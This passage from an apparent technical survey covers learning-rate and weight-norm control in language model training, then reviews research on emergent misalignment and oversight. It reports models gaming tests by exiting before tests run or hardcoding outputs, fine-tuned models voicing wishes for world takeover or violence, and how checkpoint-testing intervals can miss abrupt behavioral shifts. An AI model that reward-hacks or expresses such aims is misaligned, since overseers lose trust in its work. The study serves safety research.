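Norm control can't remove the abruptness that comes from scoring, because it doesn't change how exact match depends on per-token accuracy. In the example, exact match takes about 3,900 steps to go from 10% to 90%. This would take about 980 steps if norm control made learning four times faster, or about 15,600 if it made learning four times slower. At any of these speeds, a per-token accuracy of 90% would give an exact-match score of 35%. To see the steady improvement, researchers would have to measure per-token accuracy or the loss as well.

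## Whether the results carry over to language model pretraining

Grokking experiments train a network repeatedly on the same few thousand problems. Large language models train on most of their text about once, so they may never reach the point where grokking occurs, when a network has fitted its training data but does not yet generalize.

### Text that the model sees once

*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that a language model's training loss at each step is computed on a batch the model hasn't trained on yet. This loss therefore measures performance on unseen text, so a gap between training and test performance can't appear early in training and close later. Passages that recur many times in the data are a possible exception.

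The main cause of delay in the arithmetic experiments should also be weaker in language model pretraining. In those experiments, large logits held back generalization once a network got every training example right and its gradients had almost vanished. Language models usually finish pretraining with a loss well above zero, so they still have errors to correct. The steep delay laws from modular arithmetic are therefore a poor guide to pretraining.

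Pretraining also has abrupt changes. Baherwani and colleagues link the jumps they saw in particular abilities to the model learning certain attention patterns. Their results support an older hypothesis that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, abrupt gains in separate skills. They also attribute the higher success rate of larger models to learning these skills faster on average. If that is right, anything that speeds up learning could make the jumps happen earlier, and the effective learning rate is an obvious candidate. Most of the evidence so far is about the loss rather than abilities.

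### Norm control in practice

Weight decay is still the usual method, and it sets the weight norm only indirectly, through the balance between growth and shrinkage. In 2024, Loshchilov and colleagues introduced nGPT, a transformer that keeps the columns of its weight matrices and the vectors passing through it at length 1.

Newer methods keep the usual architecture and rescale whole weight matrices after every step. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) describes two versions, one that fixes the Frobenius norm (the weight norm used so far) and one that fixes the spectral norm (the largest singular value). A matrix with singular values of 3 and 4 has a Frobenius norm of 5 and a spectral norm of 4. Fixing the spectral norm limits how much the matrix can stretch any input, but exact rescaling takes more computation. For a square matrix, the computation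 grows with the cube of the width, compared with the square for the Frobenius norm.

Wen and colleagues introduced Hyperball, a method that keeps the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix fixed at R, its value at the start of training. Hyperball works with any existing optimizer.

1. The optimizer computes its usual update from the gradient.
2. Hyperball rescales this update to length R and multiplies it by the learning rate η.
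3. It subtracts the result from the weights.
4. It rescales the weights to norm R.

With R = 50 and η = 0.01, the step has length 0.5. If the step is perpendicular to the weights, their norm rises to 50.0025 before the last operation returns it to 50, and their direction turns by 0.01 radians. So the learning rate almost exactly equals the angle of the turn in radians, whatever the size of the gradient.

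Wen and colleagues apply Hyperball only to the attention and feed-forward matrices. They train embeddings and normalization gains with Adam because the size of these weights can affect the output. Fixing the norm of a matrix that follows a normalization layer doesn't limit what the network can compute, since the layer's gains can make up for any difference in scale. The recipe for *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget language model, uses Hyperball with Muon in much the same way.

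At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20–30% more training tokens to reach the same loss as Muon with Hyperball. Muon with weight decay had an advantage of only about 10% over AdamW. The benefit of Hyperball grew with the length of training. On a public speed benchmark, however, Muon's loss after 3,325 steps was nearly the same with Hyperball (3.278) as with weight decay (3.279).

Wen and colleagues also measured how much the best learning rate drifts with model size, by dividing the largest best value by the smallest. As they increased the number of layers from 4 to 512, the drift was about 1.4-fold for Hyperball, 3-fold for AdamW, and 4-fold for Muon with weight decay. Across their tests of depth and width, the baselines drifted 2- to 4-fold. They tried learning rates spaced a factor of 1.4 apart, so Hyperball's drift was the smallest they could have detected.

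### Matching the effective learning rate

If norm control affects training only through the effective learning rate, a suitable learning rate schedule should reproduce its effect. Liu and colleagues tested this by training language models that reached the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm, η/‖w‖, in different ways.

They first trained a reference run with a standard schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant and then lowers it. They started other runs from the reference run's weights after the initial rise, with learning rates that rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated. After every update, they rescaled each weight matrix so that the ratio of the learning rate to the matrix's norm matched the reference run. If the reference run had a learning rate of 0.001 and a norm of 10, a run with a learning rate of 0.002 had its norm set to 20.

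The loss curves nearly coincided. Over 26 comparisons, the average absolute difference in smoothed loss over the run had a median of 0.0025 and never reached 0.005. The models had between about 100 million and 1 billion parameters and included a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The result also held for three text datasets and three optimizers.

Liu and colleagues repeated one configuration, a 124-million-parameter model, with different random seeds. The average gap was 0.011 when the initial weights changed and 0.016 when the data order changed, compared with 0.0018 to 0.0026 between the matched runs of the same model.

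The matched runs had an advantage in this comparison because they shared their early training and saw the data in the same order. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* reports that moving from one batch to the next changes the loss about 50 times as much as a single update does, so runs with the same data order share most of their short-term ups and downs, whatever their effective learning rate. The gap of 0.011 is the fairer comparison because those runs also shared their data order, and the matched runs were still at least four times closer than that.

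Liu and colleagues then kept the usual forms of norm control and adjusted only the learning rate. A run without weight decay matched the loss curve of a run with weight decay to within 0.0048 on average. Its learning rate had to climb to about 0.04 to compensate for its growing weights. Muon with weight decay matched the loss curve of Muon with Hyperball to within 0.0012 after the first 7,500 steps. With the original learning rates, both pairs of curves differed substantially.

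### Why scale invariance does not explain it

If all of a network's weights were exactly scale-invariant, such a match would largely follow from the mathematics. But transformers have many weights whose size affects the output, and the match depended on three conditions.

The first is QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys right after the model computes them. Removing it raised the average gap in the 124-million-parameter model from 0.0023 to 0.0052.

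The second is that the gains of the other normalization layers must be trainable. When Liu and colleagues also fixed these gains, the gap rose to 0.0184, which is larger than the difference between seeds. This is surprising because fixing the gains brings the network closer to exact scale invariance, which should have improved the match if scale invariance were the reason for it.

The third condition is that the learning rate and norm must change slowly. Liu and colleagues made them oscillate together, which kept their ratio constant. The gap in loss was 0.0028 with two cycles over the whole run and 0.0075 with 32 cycles. This gap oscillated at the same frequency as the norm.

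Liu and colleagues suspect that some part of the network compensates for changes in the norm but needs time to do so. The gains are a natural candidate, since halving the gains before a matrix cancels the effect of doubling the matrix's entries. Trainable gains could adjust this way, but not instantly, which would explain the second and third conditions. However, the gains can't directly correct every matrix, and Liu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

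This result is consistent with the modular arithmetic experiments that held the weight norm fixed, in which the norm mattered far more than the learning rate. Those networks had no normalization, so they had no gains to adjust, and larger weights gave them larger logits.

### Effective training time as a clock

Matching two runs requires training one of them first. To predict a loss curve from a schedule, Liu and colleagues use a functional scaling law, a formula from earlier work that one of them, Lei Wu, coauthored. It gives the loss at step k as

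L∞ + S(t) + N,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. S is the signal term, which represents what the model has yet to learn. It shrinks as a power of t, the sum of all learning rates so far. N is the noise term. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and this noise fades as t increases. A higher learning rate therefore makes the model learn faster but also makes its loss noisier.

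The original law uses the ordinary learning rate. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the effective learning rate throughout, which makes t the effective training time. They fitted both versions to four runs without Hyperball, then used the fits to predict other runs. The table gives the root mean square errors.

| Runs | Error with learning rate | Error with effective learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
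| Four runs used for the fit | 0.018 | 0.013 | 1.4 |
| Four other runs without Hyperball | 0.024 | 0.013 | 1.8 |
| Two runs with Hyperball | 0.251 | 0.021 | 11.8 |

The last row shows that a law fitted to one kind of norm control can work for another. But the original version of the law was bound to do badly there, because the learning rate in Hyperball sets the angular step directly, whereas in Adam the angular step also depends on the size of the weights and of the update. The 1.8-fold improvement in the second row, where the units are the same, is a fairer measure of what the effective learning rate adds.

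The law also needs the actual effective learning rates as input. With weight decay, nobody knows these exactly until the run ends, although the equilibrium formulas could estimate them. Hyperball fixes the norm in advance, but Liu and colleagues' definition also requires the length of the optimizer's raw updates, which they measured during the run.

The law can predict how the average loss over all text changes during training, but it may not predict when a particular ability appears.

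### Delayed acceleration

Runs with norm control often have a higher loss than uncontrolled runs for much of training but finish with a lower one. Liu and colleagues call this delayed acceleration and explain it with the two terms of the law.

Without norm control, the weights grow, so the effective learning rate falls faster than scheduled. Norm control keeps the effective learning rate higher for longer, so the model learns more but also accumulates more noise. When the learning rate falls near the end of training, the noise fades and the extra learning appears as a lower loss. The figures below are invented and leave out L∞, which is the same for both runs.

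| Point in the run | Norm | Signal term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | Controlled | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Midway | Free | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| End | Controlled | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| End | Free | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

On this account, the crossover should depend on how long the final learning rate decay lasts. Liu and colleagues tested this with a model of 135 million parameters. When the learning rate fell only over the last 10% of training, the run with weight decay still ended with a higher loss than the run without it. Its loss fell below the other run's when the learning rate decay covered the last 30%.

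Letting the weight norm grow faster late in training also gave a lower final loss than a run with weight decay. The faster growth reduced the effective learning rate when the noise needed to fade. Small weights are therefore not an advantage in themselves.

Delayed acceleration makes timing harder to judge. Halfway through a run, a model with norm control may have learned more than we would infer from its loss, and possibly from its scores on tests of ability.

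### What a fixed norm leaves unsolved

Several groups have examined where Hyperball's advantage comes from. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, first asked whether it comes from removing the part of each update that is parallel to the weights. They found that this part had little direct effect on the angular step, and that the learning rate schedule and the growth of the weight norm mattered much more.

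Xiao and colleagues then changed only the learning rate of Muon with weight decay to match the angular effective learning rate of Muon with Hyperball, and did the same in reverse. Each optimizer largely reproduced the other's validation loss. Decaying the learning rate faster made Hyperball improve sooner, but it could then perform worse than ordinary Muon later in training. They conclude that a constant angular step makes the choice of schedule more important.

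Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The effective learning rate falls faster when the weight norm is free to change, but correcting for this did not remove Hyperball's advantage. When the effective rate ended at 0.047 of its peak with both methods, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss of 3.221, compared with 3.238 for ordinary Muon. The effective rates could still differ between the peak and the end, however. When Yuan and colleagues transferred Hyperball's whole schedule of effective learning rates to ordinary Muon, it also reached 3.221.

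Yuan and colleagues' method gives weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues' experiment about whether the norm has any effect of its own. In networks that are not scale-invariant, the method computes each gradient after temporarily rescaling the weights to the norm they would have under the other optimizer. It therefore copies the norm's effect on the network's output as well as the effective learning rate.

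A fixed norm can be a disadvantage. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed norm with weight decay under two learning rate schedules. With a cosine schedule, the fixed-norm run started behind and finished ahead. When the learning rate stayed constant for most of training and fell only at the end, the fixed-norm run was behind throughout and finished with a substantially higher loss. In the weight decay run, the norm grew during the constant phase and lowered the effective learning rate, which could not happen with a fixed norm.

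Yu and colleagues also matched the effective learning rate of each group of weights. When they kept the learning rate and made the norm follow its recorded course, the final gap was below 0.0002. This method should work for any network because it reproduces both the norm and the learning rate. When they instead held the norm fixed and adjusted the learning rate, which tests whether matching the effective learning rate is enough, a gap of several thousandths remained. This suggests that the norm has a small additional effect.

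They then looked for the best schedule at a fixed norm. In their model, each step moves the weights toward the best direction in proportion to the learning rate, but undoes some earlier progress in proportion to the square of the learning rate. The schedule that best balances these two effects lowers the learning rate roughly as one over the square root of time. A version of this schedule adjusted to end near zero lowered the final training loss by about 0.01 compared with a cosine schedule.

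Most of this gain came from the last part of the run. Yu and colleagues took two schedules with the same peak, final value and total learning rate, and swapped one stage at a time between them. Swapping the late stage closed about 90% of the gap in final loss, while swapping the early or middle stage had almost no effect. So two models could learn an ability at very different times and still finish with nearly the same loss.

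The claim that the best learning rate hardly depends on depth has also been challenged. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), Ren, Liu and colleagues increased width and depth together and found that, under Hyperball, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24. They argue that small changes in many layers add up, so the learning rate should fall as one over the square root of the depth. With this correction, the best value stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

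The best learning rate was also proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32, so a run with 16 times as many tokens needed a rate about 2.4 times lower. With both corrections, ordinary Muon would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to match Hyperball at the largest scale. Without them, it would have needed 0.70 times as much, so Hyperball would have been less efficient.

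If an ability appeared after a fixed amount of effective training time, it would take about 2.4 times as many steps to appear in the longer run, provided it appeared before the learning rate had fallen much. The step at which it appeared in a short trial run would therefore not carry over directly to a long one, even with the same model, data and norm.

### Equal loss and unequal abilities

Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the loss. They note that runs with matching loss curves may still differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on other tasks.

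A jump in a single ability can barely change the average loss. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss falls by only 0.0002, less than a tenth of the median gap between matched runs. Two matched runs could acquire the ability tens of thousands of steps apart with no visible difference in their loss curves.

Studies of other changes to training show that models with similar losses can differ in what they do well. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimizer that reached almost the same pretraining loss as AdamW in a 3-billion-parameter model (1.528 compared with 1.526), but its loss on benchmark tasks was 0.03 lower. Aoyama and colleagues found that models that form induction heads earlier don't consistently end with a lower or higher loss.

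Yu and colleagues' larger models, which had 35.7 billion parameters in total, differed in a similar way. With a cosine schedule, the fixed-norm model had a slightly higher training loss than the model with weight decay (1.431 vs. 1.423), but it had a lower loss on held-out text and a higher average score on 11 benchmarks (56.2 vs. 53.7). Among their smaller models, two schedules gave the same training and held-out losses to three decimal places but average scores of 29.0 and 30.0, a difference that could be chance.

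Some differences between pretrained models appear only after further training. In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), models pretrained with different learning rates had similar scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After mid-training, a second stage on selected data, the models with higher pretraining learning rates did better. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that lower pretraining loss did not guarantee better performance after fine-tuning.

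The optimizers or effective learning rates differed in most of these comparisons. So the comparisons show that the loss does not reliably predict abilities, but not that abilities would differ between runs with matched effective learning rates.

### A test for the timing of abilities

No one seems to have recorded when abilities appear in runs with matched effective learning rates. The closest work is *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies how the last layer of a language model develops. It varied only that layer's learning rate in models with 31 million parameters. Each fourfold increase halved the typical step at which the layer's features peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32.

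This may still be consistent with a fixed amount of effective training time, because these steps come so early that they may fall within the warmup. At a constant learning rate, a fixed amount would predict a fourfold change each time. But if the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number, the sum of the learning rates so far grows with the square of that number. Multiplying the learning rate by four then halves the number of steps needed to reach a given sum, as long as the weight norm changes little.

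The researchers also found that halving the warmup length left the timing unchanged. By the same reasoning, the peak should have come earlier by a factor of 1.4, but they could easily have missed that shift because their measurements near the peak were a factor of two apart. The experiment is therefore compatible with a fixed effective training time, but it doesn't test the idea, since the norm was free to change and only one layer's learning rate changed.

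A direct test could extend Liu and colleagues' method with three groups of runs:

1. Pairs of runs with the same initial weights, data order and effective learning rate, but different learning rates and norms.
2. Runs with the same settings but different seeds, to measure the ordinary spread in onset.
3. Runs with half the effective learning rate throughout.

Researchers would save frequent checkpoints of each model and record the onset and transition width of many abilities. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) provides a suitable set of tasks. In models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, performance on these tasks passed fixed thresholds in a fairly consistent order, even across model families trained on different data. It would also be useful to track induction heads, because their onset varies little between seeds.

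If onsets differed much less within the matched pairs than between seeds, the effective learning rate would determine when abilities appear as well as the loss. A larger difference would be harder to interpret. Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities emerge randomly across training steps as well as across seeds, so a tiny disturbance might shift an onset by thousands of steps. The test would then need enough pairs to compare average onsets.

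The third group would show whether effective training time determines when abilities appear. If an ability needs a fixed amount of effective training time, halving the effective learning rate should double both the onset and the transition width, measured in steps. If the ability instead needs a fixed number of examples, the onset should stay the same. Learning common patterns might depend mainly on effective training time, and learning rare ones on how often they appear in the text. In that case, changing the effective learning rate would alter the order in which abilities appear.

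The test would also have to account for delayed acceleration, since noise from a high effective learning rate could hide an ability the model has already learned. Researchers could copy the model at regular intervals and briefly lower the learning rate in each copy, as the developers of LLM-jp-4 did at three points. If the ability appeared in the copies well before the main run, part of the delay would come from noise rather than slow learning.

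## Sudden changes in behavior during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, can change a model's behavior as well as its abilities. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by expressing a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing, did not have this effect.

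Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down and shooting them.

### Low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments leave the original weights frozen and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) gives the formula. For an input h, a layer with frozen weights W₀ computes

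W₀h + (α/r)BAh,

where A and B are thin matrices, r is the adapter's rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. With rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. A reads one number from the input, and B determines the direction in which the adapter changes the output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, such an adapter has 10,000 trainable weights instead of 25 million.

The adapter's norm here is the norm of the whole product (α/r)BA. The separate norms of A and B can be misleading, because doubling B and halving A changes both norms but leaves the product the same.

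The norm of an adapter affects what the model computes, even if a normalization layer makes the output invariant to the scale of the total weights. Suppose a neuron's frozen weights are (10, 0) and its adapter adds (0, 1). The total then points about 5.7 degrees away from the original direction, and doubling the adapter raises this to 11.3 degrees. Weight decay on an adapter therefore pulls the model back toward its original behavior.

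In practice, weight decay can have very little effect on the adapter matrices A and B. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a typical recipe with 4,100 examples, a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a weight decay λ of 0.01. Even at one step per example, decay would shrink A and B by less than 0.5% over the run. The decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), is a million steps, so such an adapter never comes near an equilibrium norm.

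### Growth or rotation

An adapter can change a model's behavior by increasing in norm or by changing direction. Suppose a model misbehaves once its adapter pushes the activations more than 1 unit along some harmful direction. An adapter of norm 4 at 80 degrees to that direction pushes them only 0.69 units along it. Increasing the norm to 6 at the same angle, or reducing the angle to 75 degrees at the same norm, raises the push to 1.04 units, which is enough to cause the misbehavior.

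In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, along with a sudden turn in the adapter's path and a spike in the gradient norm. They favored the adapter's rotation as the explanation for the transition.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. To detect a turn, they drew arrows from the adapter's position at one step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between the arrows is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. An adapter that only grows gives −1, so this measure distinguishes growth from turning.

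They saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the change in behavior or recur in later phases. The path kept swinging back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had no clear spike either, apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious. However, the misalignment rates they cite for this comparison seem to come from runs with a larger, rank-32 adapter, so their evidence against Turner and colleagues is weaker than it looks.

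Rao and colleagues also found a false sudden change. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model almost immediately, and the model then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, the researchers could misalign the model again.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how much can be learned from the norm. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on several datasets and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned. They then tried to identify the dangerous checkpoints from different internal measurements, on datasets they had not used to calibrate the predictors. One set of measurements recorded how far the activations had moved along seven directions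 representing traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Total adapter norm | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Adapter norm in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the overall change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

So the total norm is a poor guide to misalignment. A further experiment compared training on dangerous sports advice with training on harmless advice for the same questions. In two of the models, harmless advice moved the activations about two thirds to three quarters as far as dangerous advice did. Yet misalignment stayed below 0.5% with the harmless advice and reached 7% to 26% with the dangerous advice.

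These tests compare different datasets, so the norm could still matter within a single run. In two of the four models, nearly all datasets, including harmless mathematics problems, moved the activations in almost the same direction within the space of the seven measurements. Dangerous and harmless runs differed mainly in how far they moved the activations. This gives some support to the growth explanation, although seven directions capture only a small part of what can change in a model.

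### Opposite predictions for norm control

This evidence could mean that the adapter learns a harmful direction early, but the behavior appears only once the norm has grown enough. Holding the norm low would then delay the behavior or keep it from appearing. It could also mean that the adapter's change in direction causes the change in behavior, and the norm merely grows at the same time. In that case, holding the norm low could make the behavior change earlier, because smaller weights change direction faster.

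Researchers can check the first interpretation by multiplying the adapter from an early checkpoint by a constant. In the example above, multiplying the adapter at 80 degrees by 1.5 is enough to cause misbehavior. If the adapter were still at a right angle to the harmful direction, no constant would cause it.

Models can learn misbehavior that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after further training on 10,000 harmless examples, a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It still misbehaved on two of the eight questions when given a coding system prompt that resembled its earlier training data. But the standard questions missed the behavior because they lacked this context, and the experiment didn't measure or control the norm.

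The decisive experiment would hold the adapter's norm at several values and record the onset, width and spread of the change in behavior. No published example has turned up, although there are methods for constraining adapters. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) mentions one, SCLoRA, that limits the growth of an adapter's singular values. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales the adapter so that each row of the combined weights has length 1, but this lets the adapter's own norm vary. For example, with a frozen row of (0.8, 0) and an adapter row of (0, 0.3), the method would double the adapter row to (0, 0.6) to bring the combined row to length 1.

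A more common defense limits changes in the model's outputs rather than the adapter's norm. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a penalty on the difference between the new model's predictions and the original's. An adapter with a large norm can still incur little penalty if it hardly changes the predictions on the training examples, so we can't infer the effect of norm control from these defenses' results.

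### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the clearest data on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds each, and compared every checkpoint with a model trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without a significant difference was at step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

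In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint. As in grokking, a narrow solution came first and a broader one later. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the loss of alignment came last, after changes in style and persona, and made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior.

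The order depends on the data, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average at about 39% progress, compared with 93% for code. No model learned 90% of the medical task before misalignment appeared. They attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and test questions about harm, so some of the early "misalignment" may be the models doing the task they were trained on.

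A late change isn't necessarily an abrupt one. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied how fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken a model's safeguards. They assume that a few directions in weight space are sensitive and that training at first moves at right angles to them. The curvature of the loss then bends the path toward the sensitive directions:

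1. The bending acts like a constant acceleration, so movement along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time.
2. The damage grows with the square of that movement.
3. The damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time, early in training.

If the damage followed this law exactly, it would be 1/16 as large at step 500 as at step 1,000, and 1/256 as large at step 250. Someone who tested the model rarely could easily mistake this smooth curve for a jump. The adapter would also grow and change direction at the same time, so there would be no separate event for either interpretation to explain.

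The scoring can make the curve even steeper. Rao and colleagues, like Betley's group, count an answer as misaligned if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the average rating falls steadily from 90 to 10 over 400 steps, and individual ratings are spread evenly within 10 points of the average. The share of misaligned answers then rises from 0% to 100% in 100 steps.

### Changing the learning rate

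If a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, a lower learning rate might allow training to end after the first change but before the second. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its alignment gap relative to a model trained on secure code fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. But the sum of the learning rates over the run was also only about 3% of the usual total, so training may have ended before most of the misalignment could develop. In that case, the lower rate delayed the misalignment but didn't prevent it.

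In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a learning-rate schedule that would lead to a better-aligned solution. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and better alignment than the other, but the largest such differences shrank as they tested more answers. The schedule therefore seems to affect how far a model gets along a path from low to high misalignment, but not which path it takes. They didn't record when misalignment began.

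This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models learn the task first, because a model can write insecure code almost every time while its training loss is still falling.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives a clearer case of delay. Penalizing changes in selected internal features prevented most misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further passes despite the penalty. Testing a limit on the norm would also require runs long enough to show whether it prevents misalignment or only delays it.

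One good argument that a tight limit could prevent damage altogether comes from Springer and colleagues' theory, in which small changes to the weights cause damage proportional to at most the square of their size. A cap on the size of the change therefore also caps the damage. But it also restricts how much of the task the model can learn, and it could even favor the wrong solution. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found general misalignment more efficient than misalignment confined to one subject. If "more efficient" means reaching the same training loss with smaller weights, a cap on the norm would push the model toward general misalignment.

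### Behavior driven by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model may discover a reward hack, a way to earn rewards without doing the task. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models which learned such hacks could become broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into its code.

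Misalignment rose as runs began to hack, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to. By the end of training, the hacking runs used a hack almost every time. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Once all the answers earn the same reward, these differences are zero and the model stops learning. Jose and Stastny conclude that each run gets about the same amount of training on hacks, whether it discovers them early or late.

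The weight norm may have little influence on when a model starts reward hacking. If a model hacks in one out of 1,000 answers and produces 64 answers per step, the first hack appears after about 16 steps on average. Until then, training has no hacks to reinforce, whatever the effective learning rate. After that, the more the model hacks, the more often training reinforces hacking, so the change speeds up.

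A lower effective learning rate could still make the transition more gradual. But the updates would continue until nearly every answer was a hack, so the model would probably end up just as misaligned. Only a limit tight enough to stop the model from learning the hack would change the outcome.

Jose and Stastny first trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Nearly all of these models were hacking within 10 to 15 steps, sooner than the others. They also became more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In other runs, Jose and Stastny instead told the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. Those models still learned to hack, but they were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack.

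## Whether steadier timing would help oversight during training

Developers oversee a training run mainly by saving checkpoints (copies of the model), testing some of them, and watching internal measurements such as the loss. If something looks wrong, they can pause the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data. A clean test at step 10,000 is good evidence about step 10,500 if behavior changes slowly, but weak evidence if behavior can change completely within 500 steps.

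Checkpoints therefore give less assurance when behavior changes sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the inner workings of neural networks, including ways to detect such changes and the internal signs that precede them. It describes forecasting a model's behavior as one way studying the learning process could improve safety.

### Anthropic's testing rules

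Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, ties its deadlines to the calendar and to deployment, and sets no interval for tests within a training run. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, requires a public risk report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

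An earlier version of the policy did set an interval between rounds of tests. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it once finished a round three days past the three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. According to the same review, from October 2024, the tests were also supposed to establish a sixfold safety margin in scale, but Anthropic's techniques could not predict such a margin confidently, so it relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

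Some oversight doesn't depend on scheduled tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, covers checks on the training environments and data. The August report also describes automated monitoring during training and a review before a model goes into internal use. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit. The company can therefore act on a test result at any step, but its policy doesn't guarantee a test close to the step where behavior changes.

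### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose overseers test a model every 1,000 steps, and a behavior takes 500 steps to go from nearly absent to nearly complete. If the change is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, there is a 50% chance that a test happens during it. If the change takes 2,000 steps, at least two tests always happen during it.

The time left to react depends even more strongly on the width. Let W be the transition width and T the interval between tests. The average number of steps from the first test inside the change to the end of the change is W − T/2 if W is larger than T, and W²/(2T) if W is smaller, counting a missed change as zero.

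| Transition width (steps) | Chance that a test falls inside | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 500 | 50% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 500 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 1,500 |

Widening the change from 500 to 2,000 steps doubles the chance of catching it midway but gives overseers 12 times as long to respond.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives a real example of a change between checkpoints. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, induction heads were nearly absent at 1.07 billion training tokens and well developed at about 2.1 billion, the next checkpoint that Howe examined. Anyone who tested only these checkpoints would have missed the transition.

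A test run during the change must also be sensitive enough to detect it. Suppose a fine-tuned model will eventually give misaligned answers 7% of the time. When the change is 10% complete, the rate is 0.7%. A test with 100 answers then has about a 50% chance of including at least one misaligned answer, while a test with 500 answers has a 97% chance. Small tests can therefore miss the early part of the change, which leaves a shorter period in which they are useful.

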